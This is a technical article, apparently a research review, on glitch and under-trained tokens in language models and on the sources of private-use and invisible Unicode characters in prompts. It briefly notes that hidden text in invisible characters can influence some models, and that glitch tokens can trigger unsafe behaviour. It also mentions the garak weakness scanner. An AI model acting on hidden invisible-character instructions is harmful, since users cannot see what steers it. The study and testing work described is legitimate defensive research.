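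Other studies describe symptoms that the five types don't capture well. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " Smartstocks", it sometimes stopped after the opening quotation mark. An older GPT-3 model answered "I can't hear you", spelled " strutConnector" as "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L", and responded to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often either gave a wrong string and then couldn't tell it from the right one, or started repeating themselves. One rare character seemed to make GPT-4o produce its end-of-text marker, which would cut the answer short.

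Glitch tokens can also make answers longer. When Li and colleagues set no limit on length, the models they tested wrote an average of 199 tokens in response to a glitch token and 59 in response to a normal one.

### Failures in practical tasks

Few people need a model to spell "BundleOrNil", so Tang and colleagues tested glitch tokens in three more realistic tasks. The models had to answer a question about something whose name contained the token, copy a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly, and complete code that used the string as a variable or function name. The researchers drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random for each of five models, including Qwen3.8 and Llama 3.1 70B.

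On average, the models failed at least one of the three tasks on 70.7% of the tokens. The rate was similar across models, from 67.4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 74.6% for the smallest Gemma 4 model tested. Exact copying was the hardest task, with 39.5% correct, followed by the questions (43.7%) and the code (52.6%).

These failure rates are high, especially since the sample included tokens whose only earlier failure was a wrong character count. However, Tang and colleagues don't report how often the same models fail with ordinary tokens. Even a good model sometimes miscopies a sentence or gives an irrelevant answer about an obscure name, so the tokens can't be responsible for all of the 70.7%. But the models did considerably better when the researchers encoded the same strings with different tokens, so the original tokens are responsible for a good part of that figure.

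### Repeatable but impossible to foresee

"Unpredictable" can mean that a model gives different answers to the same prompt, or that nobody could guess its answer from the prompt. The two are easy to confuse because chat services normally choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so any prompt can produce varying answers.

A setting called the temperature, τ, controls this randomness. The software divides every score by it before applying the softmax:

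p_i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

As the temperature τ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one. By convention, a temperature of zero means always choosing that token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

Models often respond to glitch tokens with answers that are repeatable but impossible to foresee. A contributor to the online thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 very reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", whereas text-davinci-002 reliably said "disperse". Nothing in the string suggests either word, but the answers were consistent enough for the contributor to use them to tell which models were related.

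Rumbelow and Watkins also found that, for many strange tokens, the same prompt produced different answers in OpenAI's online test environment, even with the temperature at zero. Asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", a GPT-3 model answered "You are not a robot" about half the time and "You are a banana" the rest of the time. They guessed that the model had so little information about the token that several answers had nearly equal scores, and that tiny rounding errors then decided between them.

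Rounding errors do occur, but glitch tokens don't cause them. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests a server is processing together. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that, in practice, neither commercial language models nor open models run on people's own hardware are fully repeatable at temperature zero. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's first post had found that, with natural prompts, the probability of a likely token could shift by about 1% between calls.

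A shift of that size can reverse the order of two leading candidates with probabilities of 40.1% and 39.9%, but not of two at 90% and 5%. Rumbelow and Watkins's guess about near-ties is therefore plausible. If it is right, glitch tokens are unusually good at revealing an instability that every prompt shares. They didn't publish the scores or a comparison with ordinary prompts, so the guess is unconfirmed.

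### Ordinary tokens in a rare arrangement

Models can also behave this way without rare tokens. In July 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 noticed that it sometimes answered a nearly empty message with a long invented document. The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* gives the example of "see the below" followed only by a dash on its own line. Claude might respond with a story, a proof or an imaginary conversation. When the poster asked why it had written this, Claude consistently replied that the text had come from the user.

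Other people had mixed success reproducing the effect. One saw it in about 70% of attempts. Another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the programming interface (API). Some thought Anthropic had already fixed the website.

A post on the technology blog Austin's Nerdy Things, *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), studied the effect more systematically, though still informally. The blogger had Claude itself run the tests, with 649 calls through Amazon Bedrock and 720 through Anthropic's API, and had an OpenAI model review the statistics.

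Ten identical messages consisting only of "---" produced answers of between 17 and 4,867 tokens. The example request in the post leaves the temperature at its default, so random sampling probably accounts for much of this spread. It isn't evidence of variation at temperature zero. The more surprising finding is that Claude wrote long documents at all, and that small changes to the message stopped it:

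| Message | Average length of answer in tokens |
|---|---|
| ## | 1,849 |
| --- | 1,326 |
| *** | 254 |
| -- | 96 |
| hi | 34 |

In Markdown, a text format widely used online, "##" begins a heading and "---" draws a horizontal line. Two hyphens do neither, and Claude correctly answered that the message looked empty. The blogger concluded that Claude was treating the message as the start of a document and continuing it, as a model does before its developers train it to act as an assistant.

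Another test supports this: when the message ended with the line "layout: post" under three hyphens, some answers began with "_id:" or "_title:", turning the user's last word into "post_id" or "post_title". But when an ordinary sentence broke off mid-word, Claude pointed out in all 12 trials that the message seemed incomplete.

The system prompt, text in which developers tell the model its role before the user's message, had a large effect. Without one, Claude responded to "---" with an invented document in 7 to 10 of every 12 calls to Anthropic's API. A system prompt that described Claude as chatting with a user through a messaging interface reduced this to 0 of 24. When the prompt said only that Claude was a helpful assistant, it invented documents in 9 of 12 calls without reasoning first, and in 1 of 12 with reasoning switched on.

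Ordinary words could also cause refusals. The unfinished title "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" led to a refusal in all 12 calls. Replacing "Cartographer" with "Blacksmith", or removing the number, eliminated the refusals. The API counted some generated text before withholding it, so a separate safety filter may have been responsible.

The post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* doesn't show that glitch tokens persist in current models, though Tang and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do. Hyphens, number signs and the words "see the below" are common, and almost certainly appeared many times in Claude's training data. A user message containing nothing else must have been rare. If "---" were an under-trained token, its embedding would be uninformative in any message, but it became harmless once a sentence described the conversation.

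Their source for GPT-6 is weak evidence too, because it is a bug report about a model repeating a token endlessly, and repetition doesn't require a rare token. In one of the blogger's tests, Claude drafted a correct reply to an almost empty message, then wrote "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times before giving that reply. The evidence from GPT-5 and Qwen3.8 is better because researchers tested those models on particular tokens.

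To fix the problem, a developer can remove or retrain a token that the model has hardly seen, but the model has already had enough training on "---" as a piece of text. In the blogger's tests, telling the model that it was in a conversation worked better.

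## How are such tokens found, and how common are they?

The most direct way to find glitch tokens is to test every token in the vocabulary, but this typically took Li and colleagues more than a week. Most detection methods therefore first pick out the tokens worth testing. Estimates of how common glitch tokens are range from a fraction of 1% of a vocabulary to almost 20%, mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as failing a test.

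### Checking the vocabulary

Land and Bartolo first check the tokenizer, without running the model. They turn each token into text, tokenize that text again and see whether they get the same token back. If they don't, the token is unreachable, like the emoji that Cohere added to Command R by hand. The check can also expose mistakes in a tokenizer's configuration. HTML tags in Gemma's vocabulary failed it, and the Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem.

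This check doesn't find rare tokens. In the small vocabulary built from "zinc", "tin" and "gold", encoding the text "zin" gives token 257 again, so the token passes, even though it would never appear in training on that sample.

The check can't be applied to partial-character tokens, because their bytes don't form text on their own. Land and Bartolo list these tokens separately and leave them out of the final prompting test, along with the unreachable tokens. The token for the byte EE, which begins the encoding of the private-use character U+E200, could therefore be badly under-trained and still not appear in their totals. The embeddings of single-byte tokens do show which bytes were rare or absent in a model's training data, but researchers have to examine them separately.

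### Ranking tokens by their embeddings

The second step uses the marks that training leaves on unseen tokens, which tend to have short input embeddings and output embeddings that point in a shared direction. If a model has separate input and output tables, Land and Bartolo rank its tokens by the length of the input embedding:

‖E_in,i‖ = √(Σ_k E_in,i,k²)

The shortest embeddings are the most suspicious. In a model with tied embeddings, predictions change the rows of unseen tokens too, so Land and Bartolo use direction instead. They choose a set R of tokens that the model almost certainly never saw, such as numbered placeholders or the bytes F5 to FF, and average their output embeddings:

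u = (1/|R|) Σ_{j∈R} E_out,j

They then calculate each token's cosine distance from this average:

d_i = 1 − (E_out,i · u) / (‖E_out,i‖ ‖u‖)

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, 1 means they are at right angles, and 2 means they are opposite. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the two unused tokens had the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (1.1, −0.1), which average to (1, 0). A token with the row (0.8, 0.6) would have a distance of 0.2 from that average and one with (−0.6, 0.8) would have a distance of 1.6, so the first is more suspicious. A row of (4, 3) would also have a distance of 0.2, because only direction counts.

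Input embedding length works best for finding these tokens when weight decay has shrunk the embeddings of unused tokens almost to zero, as in OLMo v1.7. Land and Bartolo found that it still worked well for GPT-NeoX and Pythia, but they had to use the output embeddings for the first version of OLMo, which had no weight decay.

The two measures also give different results for markers that open a text, such as Jamba's. The input row of such a marker looks normal, but its output row looks like that of an unseen token.

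The length measure would also miss the untranslatable Chinese advertising phrases in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. Their embeddings are unusually long, so a ranking that starts with the shortest would put them last.

Land and Bartolo tried more elaborate versions of the direction measure because the rows of Gemma's table all resemble one another. Subtracting the average row from every row raised the number of confirmed tokens in Gemma 2B from 3,161 to 3,310, but removing the main shared direction lowered it to 2,889. Neither version consistently improved the results across seven models, so they kept the simple measure.

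### Asking the model to repeat the token

A ranking doesn't show where the under-trained tokens end and the normal ones begin, so Land and Bartolo prompt the model with the most suspicious 2% of tokens. The first prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly and gives a long series of examples, all using the token being tested. The second asks what the token means, after an example in which an assistant begins its answer by quoting the phrase it was asked about. The third repeats the token many times.

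The model writes three tokens in response to each prompt, at a temperature of zero. Land and Bartolo record the highest probability that the tested token *t* receives at any position *j* after any prompt *k*:

m(t) = max_k max_j p_k,j(t)

The test confirms a token as under-trained if m(t), the highest of its nine measured probabilities, is below 0.01. This is a very strict standard for failure, because a single probability of 0.01 or more clears the token.

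They ran the same prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo v1.7 to see how much they missed by testing only the top-ranked 2%. They confirmed 191, of which 175 were among the 993 at the top of the ranking (up to 179, depending on the embedding measure). The other 48,582 tokens contained only 16 more, or about one in 3,000. In OLMo, then, testing only the top 2% missed about 8% of the confirmed tokens.

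The 2% cutoff probably misses more bad tokens in models that have many of them. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so some tokens beyond the cutoff would probably fail too.

Prompting a model to repeat a token can also give misleading results. A model with a strong bias towards English may translate a foreign word instead of repeating it, and so fail the test on a well-trained token. Land and Bartolo also warn that some tokens pass their test but still cause errors in ordinary use.

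### Searching for uncertain answers

Some detection methods rely more on how the model behaves. GlitchHunter, a program by Li and colleagues, uses both embeddings and behaviour. It groups tokens with similar embeddings, tests for failures in each group and searches further only in the groups that have them. They report that it took 80% less time than testing every token and found 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

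Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token, supply the beginning of the answer up to the opening quotation mark, and measure the entropy of the model's prediction for what comes next:

H(t) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. If the model assigns 99% probability to one token and 1% to another, the entropy is about 0.06. If it splits the probability equally between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69, and if it splits it equally among a hundred, the entropy is 4.61.

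Measuring this for every token would mean running the model on every token, which is what the method is supposed to avoid. Wu and colleagues instead measure the entropy at one token, *c*, and calculate its gradient with respect to that token's embedding, e_c. This gives an estimate for any other token *t*:

Ĥ(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e_t − e_c)

The estimate is a linear approximation of the entropy, so it is reliable only for small differences between embeddings. The program therefore considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of *c*. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and repeats the process from there. When Wu and colleagues removed the restriction to near neighbours, the program found far fewer glitch tokens.

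In a comparison of three search methods, a token counted as a glitch token if the model failed to make it the most probable next token in all three test prompts. After 2,000 candidates per model, GlitchMiner had found an average of 980 glitch tokens in ten models, Land and Bartolo's ranking 886, and GlitchHunter 83. The gap between the first two was widest in Llama 2 7B, where GlitchMiner found 532 and the ranking found 186. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking had found more than GlitchMiner after 1,000 candidates (664 to 568) but fewer after 2,000 (935 to 1,164). This makes sense if the worst tokens are quick to find by their short embeddings and the rest are harder to recognise.

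GlitchHunter's 83 is surprisingly low, since Li and colleagues reported that up to 99% of the tokens it picked out were real glitches. They used a different test of failure. GlitchHunter also returns tokens in groups, so it may do badly when its first 2,000 suggestions are treated as a ranked list.

A search for high entropy could also miss some glitch tokens, because a model that is confident about a wrong answer has low entropy. ChatGPT, for example, very reliably read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". Wu and colleagues found that glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal ones in every model they tested, but individual glitch tokens could still have low entropy.

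### Testing every token

The developers of GlitchQuiz went back to testing everything. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, introduced it as a framework inspired by the way people learn language. Much of the same team used it again for *GlitchPatch*, where Tang and colleagues describe the tasks and the scoring:

| Task | What the model has to do | Correct answer |
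|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeat the string | Exactly the same bytes |
| Spelling | Spell it character by character | The same characters in the same order |
| Length | Count the characters | The number of Unicode characters |

In GlitchQuiz, the model answers at a temperature of zero and may write up to 64 tokens. A token counts as a glitch token if the model gets even one answer wrong. If the token's bytes don't form valid text, the model has to spell and count bytes instead, so the test covers the partial-character tokens that Land and Bartolo leave out.

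Testing every token can catch those that embedding and entropy methods miss, but it is slow. Qwen3.8 has 248,320 vocabulary entries, so running the three tasks on each one requires almost 745,000 answers.

### Models without public weights

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's embeddings or calculate its gradients, and they often can't see its probabilities. They can still ask it to repeat strings, but it's hard to know which ones to try.

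If a company publishes its model's tokenizer, researchers can test the model on suspect tokens found in an open model that uses the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo tried tokens from Qwen and Llama 3 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which share most of those models' vocabulary, and many of them caused errors. The same approach works for GPT-5. *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's description of its open models, confirms that they use GPT-4o's tokenizer with extra tokens for formatting chats.

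Researchers can also find candidates using only the vocabulary. Anthropic published a tokenizer for Claude 2, and Land and Bartolo searched it for long tokens contained in even longer ones, since the shorter ones are likely to be merge fragments. For example, they found "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum". Claude 2.1 had trouble with some of these fragments. None of them caused trouble for the Claude 3 models, which appear to have a different tokenizer.

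The wording of the test affects the results. Land and Bartolo put the strings into a Python list called "passwords" and asked the model to move each one to its own line without changing anything. They often added a label before the string because models tend to drop a space that follows a quotation mark, even with normal tokens.

A control, such as a second model given the same string, helps to show that a failure comes from the token rather than from a difficult string. For *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke asked both OpenAI's models and Claude 4 to translate Chinese advertising phrases. Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the phrases were translatable and the failures came from OpenAI's models.

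The program garak, which checks language models for weaknesses, has a ready-made test that asks a model to repeat known glitch strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". Passing it is weak evidence that a recent model has no glitch tokens. The tokens most likely to cause trouble in a new model are not yet on any list, and many of the strings in the test come from GPT-2's vocabulary and are split into common pieces by newer tokenizers.

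*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that glitch tokens can cause unsafe behaviour across model families and tokenizers, including in commercial systems. If so, a list of glitch tokens from one model may help test another, even when their vocabularies differ. But a string that is one token in the first model may be several in the second, so a failure on that string doesn't prove that the second model has a glitch token.

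### Two very different estimates

Land and Bartolo report that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary, though they confirmed only 6 in Jamba, about 0.01% of its vocabulary, and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B, or 1.6%. Tang and colleagues used GlitchQuiz on ten models and found shares from 11.86% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 19.50% (Mistral 7B).

The two studies overlap enough for a direct comparison. Both tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 128,256 tokens and a version of Mistral 7B, and Wu and colleagues did too. *GlitchPatch* also gives the totals that GlitchQuiz would have produced with fewer tasks:

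| What counts as a glitch token | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never reaches 1% probability; top 2% tested (Land and Bartolo) | 556 (0.4%) | 53 (0.2%) |
| Not the first choice in any of three prompts; 2,000 candidates tested (Wu and colleagues) | 1,164 (0.9%) | 302 (0.9%) |
| Fails repetition; all tested (Tang and colleagues) | 11,733 (9.1%) | 3,058 (9.6%) |
| Fails repetition or spelling; all tested | 16,579 (12.9%) | 4,400 (13.8%) |
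| Fails repetition, spelling or length; all tested | 22,026 (17.2%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

(The versions differ slightly. Land and Bartolo tested Llama 3 and the others Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues tested version 0.2 of Mistral 7B and the others version 0.3.)

Failures at spelling and counting are the easiest part of the gap to explain, because a model can use a token correctly without having learned its letters. In Llama 3.1 8B, 5,447 tokens failed only the length task, and another 4,846 failed the spelling task but not the repetition task. Together these are almost half of the 22,026 tokens.

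Failing the length task doesn't show that a token is under-trained, because the characters in long words and strings of punctuation are harder to count than those in short words, however common the tokens are. Tang and colleagues defend the task by pointing out that at least 80 to 88% of each vocabulary passes it, so the models aren't simply unable to count characters. Their paper doesn't break the failures down by length or frequency.

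Dropping both tasks still leaves 11,733 tokens in Llama, 21 times Land and Bartolo's 556. Testing only the top 2% can't explain much of this gap. Even if the tokens they missed were ten times as frequent in Llama as in OLMo, testing the rest would add only about 400. Leaving out partial-character and unreachable tokens doesn't explain it either. The 2,540 tokens they tested are 2% of about 127,000, so they must have excluded only around 1,200.

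Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each test counts as a failure to repeat a token. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 20% and a wrong one 25%. At a temperature of zero it writes the wrong one, so the token fails GlitchQuiz's test, but it easily passes Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold. Land and Bartolo also accept the best result from three prompts, two of which show the model the token many times. GlitchQuiz gives a plain instruction and requires the exact bytes, so a dropped space could be enough to fail.

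The total from Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. Their test for glitch tokens is stricter than GlitchQuiz's and more lenient than Land and Bartolo's, and their total falls between the other two. Their total is also incomplete. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 568 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 candidates and 596 among the second 1,000, so the rate had not fallen when they stopped.

Li and colleagues used the same three tasks as GlitchQuiz but showed the model three correct examples before each question. They found 7,895 glitch tokens, 4.3% of the vocabularies they tested, which is well below the lowest rate in *GlitchPatch*. They tested different models, so the examples may not fully explain the lower rate, but a better prompt could plausibly remove many failures.

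### How many of these tokens are under-trained?

Failures that depend on a model's general ability should become less common in larger models, even if the vocabulary stays the same. On GlitchQuiz, Llama 3.1 70B failed on 15,878 tokens, compared with 22,026 for the 8B version. The share that failed only the length task also fell, from 25% to 15%. Some of the smaller model's failures therefore have little to do with how often the token appeared in its training data.

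Land and Bartolo's totals also vary between models with the same vocabulary, so the number of bad tokens can't be determined from the vocabulary alone. They confirmed 3,161 bad tokens in Gemma 2B but 800 in Gemma 7B, and 306 in Command R but 75 in the larger Command R+. A bigger model may learn more from a few examples, or its developers may have trained it on more text.

The tokens that GlitchQuiz adds shouldn't all be dismissed, either. Models often failed on tokens from this broader group in practical tests of copying, answering questions and completing code, although Tang and colleagues reported no comparison with normal tokens. They also fixed most GlitchQuiz failures by spelling the same strings with other tokens. This doesn't prove that the original tokens were rare, since splitting any word into smaller pieces could make its letters easier to list.

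Running GlitchQuiz on OLMo v1.7 would settle much of this, because OLMo's developers have counted how often each token occurred in training. If most failures were on tokens with low counts, the higher estimates would be measuring under-training after all. I would guess that many repetition failures are on uncommon tokens and that most length-only failures are not.

### Choosing a figure

To estimate how much of a vocabulary is wasted, a developer can take Land and Bartolo's figure and add the unreachable and partial-character tokens they list separately. Reserved tokens can make up a large part of the total. In gpt-oss, they account for most of the roughly 936 tokens with very short embeddings, which are about 0.5% of its 201,088 tokens.

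For a company that needs a model to copy product codes or database fields exactly, the repetition results in *GlitchPatch* are more relevant than the totals that include spelling and length. The repetition results range from 6.8% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8 27B to 9.6% in Mistral 7B. A copying error causes the same problem for the company whether it comes from a rare token or an ordinary mistake by the model. The totals matter for tasks that involve letters, such as word games or checking the length of a password.

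These percentages count each vocabulary entry once, however rarely it appears in text, so they don't show how often a user should expect trouble. Li and colleagues tried to measure that by counting the glitch tokens they had found in three public collections of instructions and chats. On average, the tokens made up 2.1 to 3.4% of the text, which would mean several on every page.

That is hard to believe of under-trained tokens, which should be rare in ordinary text almost by definition. The tests probably also flagged some very common tokens. For example, Vicuna 13B, a model based on Llama, failed to spell "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", and a few tokens that common could account for much of the total. Someone running a service would learn more by testing which tokens their own model fails to repeat, then counting those tokens in real user prompts.

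## Where do private-use and invisible characters in prompts come from?

Hardly anyone types a private-use character on purpose. Most reach a model inside other text, such as a paragraph a user copies from a PDF or a web page an agent reads. The person who wrote that text usually had a good reason for using the character. Invisible characters arrive the same way, and people also enter many of them unknowingly when they choose an emoji.

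### What people use private-use characters for

People sometimes need to write a script or letter before Unicode includes it. Fonts from SIL, an organisation that works on minority languages, have such letters at private-use code points. SuikaWiki, a Japanese wiki, mentions the Tai Viet script of Vietnam, which users wrote with private-use code points before Unicode added it. When Unicode adds a script, its letters get new code points, so older documents still contain the private-use ones until someone converts them.

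Other communities maintain lists for letters that Unicode may never include. The Medieval Unicode Font Initiative has a specification for medieval manuscripts. In a report on GNU's bug tracker, a user of the text editor Emacs pointed its developers to data for this specification. The ConScript Unicode Registry publishes tables for invented scripts. The blog post *Unicode, Tolkien, and Privacy* (2025) connects private use with J.R.R. Tolkien, who invented several scripts.

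In East Asia, private use is older than Unicode. Japanese computer makers let users add rare Chinese characters, known as gaiji, to the built-in set, and Unicode needed private-use code points so that this text could be converted to Unicode and back. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs still publishes fonts for its national character standard that cover the private-use range starting at U+F0000, according to harjit.moe's *Attributions and terms for webfonts used on character set chart pages*.

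In a discussion of text encodings on the web, the font engineer Lunde (2017) put the chance that 24 East Asian characters with private-use code points would appear in genuine documents at "somewhere between very slim and none". But all 24 were vertical punctuation marks or parts of Chinese characters, which few people need by themselves, so other private-use characters may well be more common.

Companies use private-use characters for logos and for signals inside their software. By convention, companies assign them from the top of the main range, U+F8FF, downward, while users assign them from U+E000 upward. Apple's logo is at U+F8FF. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a company that reserves a code point for an operation such as "move" or "copy". OpenAI's models use several private-use characters to mark citations in their answers.

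Icon fonts such as Font Awesome are another source. They treat each icon as a letter, so a web designer can size and colour the magnifying glass on a search button like text. Most of the icons have private-use code points. Many websites keep these code points in a style sheet, which text-extraction programs usually ignore, but others put them directly in the page's text. In either case, saving the page as a PDF can put them in the PDF's text.

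### How a character loses its meaning

Typographers often draw the letters f and i as a single joined shape, called a ligature. According to SuikaWiki, older fonts have the "fi" ligature at U+F001 and the "fl" ligature at U+F002. A document in such a font may therefore store the word "final" as U+F001 followed by "nal". What happens to U+F001 next depends on where the text goes:

| Destination | What U+F001 becomes |
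|---|---|
| The original font | fi |
| Font Awesome | A musical note |
| A font with nothing at U+F001 | Usually an empty box |
| A language model's tokenizer | The bytes EF 80 81 |

A model that receives text doesn't receive the font, so it can only guess what a private-use character means from the surrounding words. The guess is easy in "the ?nal report" but much harder if the missing letters belong to a surname or a product code.

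Bullets in Word documents are often private-use characters, which have no standard meaning. The old Symbol font numbers its shapes from 00 to FF, and Windows programs treat these numbers as the code points U+F000 to U+F0FF. The bullet is number B7, so a copied list may have U+F0B7 in front of each item instead of the standard bullet, U+2022. A person who pastes the list into a chat may see an empty box, or a normal bullet if the chat program has a suitable font.

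Two companies can also choose the same code point for different characters. *Troublesome characters*, a page about private-use characters in Wolfram's mathematics software, records that the font SF Mono has a small capital A at U+F761, which Wolfram's software also uses. When the software exports text, it avoids this ambiguity by writing out the name of each private-use character, which a model can read without the font.

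SuikaWiki points out that there is no standard way to record whose definition of private-use characters a text follows. In 2009, a Firefox user, meliste, complained in *Add Unicode Private Use Area Font Option* that these characters were inaccessible unless users changed their fonts for every script on the page. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, declined to add the requested setting.

### PDFs and databases

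A PDF can display correctly and still produce bad text when copied or extracted. The file mainly specifies which numbered shapes to draw, from which font, and where. It can also include a table that maps those shapes to characters so that the text can be searched and copied. If the table maps the "fi" ligature to the private-use character U+F001, the reader sees "final" but copies U+F001 followed by "nal". If the table is missing, the program that extracts the text has to guess which characters the shapes represent.

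SuikaWiki advises embedding the font when saving private-use characters in a PDF, and not using such characters otherwise. Embedding the font helps a human reader on another computer, but not a model that receives only the extracted text. A model that receives an image of the page avoids this problem because it gets the same shapes as the reader.

Text can also change on its way through a database. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) audits how well four services that supply biomedical abstracts preserve 51 unusual code points. These include thin spaces, no-break spaces and the micro sign (U+00B5), which looks just like the Greek letter mu (U+03BC) in most fonts. None of these is a private-use character, but someone checking an abstract by eye could easily miss that a service had replaced one.

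### Private-use characters in web text

In *Private-Use Area Characters in the Wild* (2026), Benton, Kirov, Alexander Gutkin and two other colleagues at Google searched large multilingual collections of web text for private-use characters, to find out whether these were real letters or noise. They used filters to pick out the strings of linguistic interest and compared how these were distributed across scripts and writing systems. Only a small proportion of paragraphs contained private-use characters, but that still came to millions.

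Web collections are so big that even a small proportion of their paragraphs can be a large number. In a collection of ten billion paragraphs, for example, one in every 5,000 would be two million paragraphs.

The study's main finding is that words with private-use characters can be a sign of an under-represented language, since speakers of well-supported languages rarely need private-use letters. Benton and Kirov also explored whether an ordinary language model could separate letters from punctuation and other noise. The surrounding text often helps with this. A private-use character in the middle of a word is probably a letter, and one at the start of every line is probably a bullet.

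Identifying the language of such text is harder. In a study in *Proceedings of the Third Workshop on Computation and Written Language* (2026), edited by Gorman, four of the same researchers examined the palochka, a letter in many languages of the North Caucasus that people often replace with a look-alike. They ran GlotLID, a program that identifies languages, on web paragraphs containing a look-alike, before and after standardising the letter. After the change, the program found significantly more text in some of the 14 languages tested and less in others. But when the researchers checked by hand, only 41% of the gains and 46% of the losses were correct.

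*Language ID in the Wild* (2020) describes a similar problem in an earlier attempt to collect web text in about a thousand languages. For each rare language, the program that identified languages tended to mistake a particular kind of internet noise for that language, and in some cases most of the collected text was noise. Having its own script usually didn't protect a language from this, although Divehi, the language of the Maldives, was an exception. Some of the text that Benton and Kirov link to rare languages could be mislabelled too, so the millions of paragraphs are better evidence of how common private-use characters are than of how much rare-language text there is.

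These figures are for web pages, not prompts. Prompts probably contain relatively more bullets and ligatures, because people often paste from office documents and PDFs. An agent that browses the web will encounter a mixture closer to Benton and Kirov's.

Developers often remove such characters from training text. *uniblock* (2019) describes a 2018 competition to clean up translated sentences, in which every team filtered the text by character in some way. One team deleted every line that contained a character from Unicode's "other" category, which includes private-use characters and joiners. A model trained on text cleaned this way would have been exposed to few of these characters, but its users would still paste them into prompts.

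### What invisible characters are for

Neighbouring letters in Arabic script normally connect. The Persian word for "I want", *mi-khāham*, consists of a prefix and a verb, and careful writers keep the two visibly apart without a full space by using the zero width non-joiner (U+200C), which Iran's national character standard defines as a "pseudo space".

The zero width joiner (U+200D) signals that the characters on either side should be connected more closely. In many Indian scripts, a sign called the virama removes the vowel from a consonant. A joiner after the virama signals that the consonant should take a shortened "half-form", while a non-joiner in the same place usually makes the virama itself visible. The joiner also combines emoji. A woman, a joiner and a laptop form a single picture of a woman at a computer, but software that doesn't support the combination shows the woman and the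 laptop separately.

Variation selectors specify which form of a character to display. Mongolian needs them for some letters, and East Asian users need them when a particular form of a Chinese character matters, as it may in a name. The most familiar is probably U+FE0F, which selects the colourful emoji version of a character. The emoji for the "#" key on a telephone consists of an ordinary "#", U+FE0F and a third character that adds the key around it.

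The Unicode Consortium lists the combinations in which a variation selector has an effect. In any other combination, the selector doesn't change what appears on screen, but it remains in the text and the tokenizer still has to encode it.

Several other invisible characters have useful functions too, but can easily end up where nobody wants them:

| Character | Function | How it goes astray |
|---|---|---|
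| Soft hyphen (U+00AD) | Shows where a word may break at the end of a line | It stays inside the word when someone copies it |
| Zero width space (U+200B) | Marks possible line breaks in languages without spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer | It stays in a long web address that a site has made easier to wrap |
| Direction controls (such as U+202B and U+202C) | Arrange text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English | Someone copies or deletes only one of a pair |
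| Byte order mark (U+FEFF) | Identifies the encoding at the start of a file | A program joins several files and leaves the mark in the middle |

Keeping direction controls paired is difficult. A text editor would have to correct both the copied text and the place it came from, and the Unicode Consortium notes that few programs do this properly. On screen, the damage is limited because an unpaired control stops having an effect at the end of the paragraph.

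Stray byte order marks are a particular risk for programs that build a prompt from several files. In UTF-8 the mark is the bytes EF BB BF. If a program adds a second file without removing its mark, those three bytes end up between the last word of the first file and the first word of the second. The developer may not notice, because the two words may look adjacent. The Unicode Consortium advises developers to discard the mark when they read a UTF-8 file.

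People also hide text in invisible characters deliberately, and Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, found that some models respond to it.

### How the flag of England got into a vocabulary

Unicode introduced tag characters to label the language of a text, but this proved complicated and unnecessary, and Unicode discouraged their use in version 5.1. In version 9.0, it gave them a new purpose in emoji, including the flags of England, Scotland and Wales.

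The flag of England looks like one character but consists of seven code points:

- a black flag, U+1F3F4
- five tag characters that stand for the letters g, b, e, n and g (Great Britain, England)
- a cancel tag, U+E007F, which ends the sequence

Each of the flag's seven characters takes four bytes in UTF-8, so the flag takes up 28 bytes. Software that doesn't recognise the sequence normally shows only the black flag, because the other six characters are invisible.

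Wikipedia articles often show small pictures of flags, for example next to athletes' names. When a Wikipedia conversion program replaced a picture of the English flag with the flag emoji, it added six invisible tag characters that nobody had typed. This explains how the program could add so many invisible characters to the text used to build Command R's vocabulary.

The emoji's bytes also help to explain the partial-character tokens that Land and Bartolo found. Every tag character in the flag starts with the same three bytes, F3 A0 81. The tag for "g", for instance, is F3 A0 81 A7, and the cancel tag is F3 A0 81 BF. One flag therefore contains the three-byte sequence six times. Byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent adjacent pairs first, so a few thousand flags could easily be enough to create tokens for parts of these characters.

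The tokens show that the flag was common in the text Cohere used to build Command R's vocabulary. Cohere may have trained the model on different text, so we can't infer from the tokens how often the flag appeared in the training data.

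## What happens when a model reads or writes such characters?

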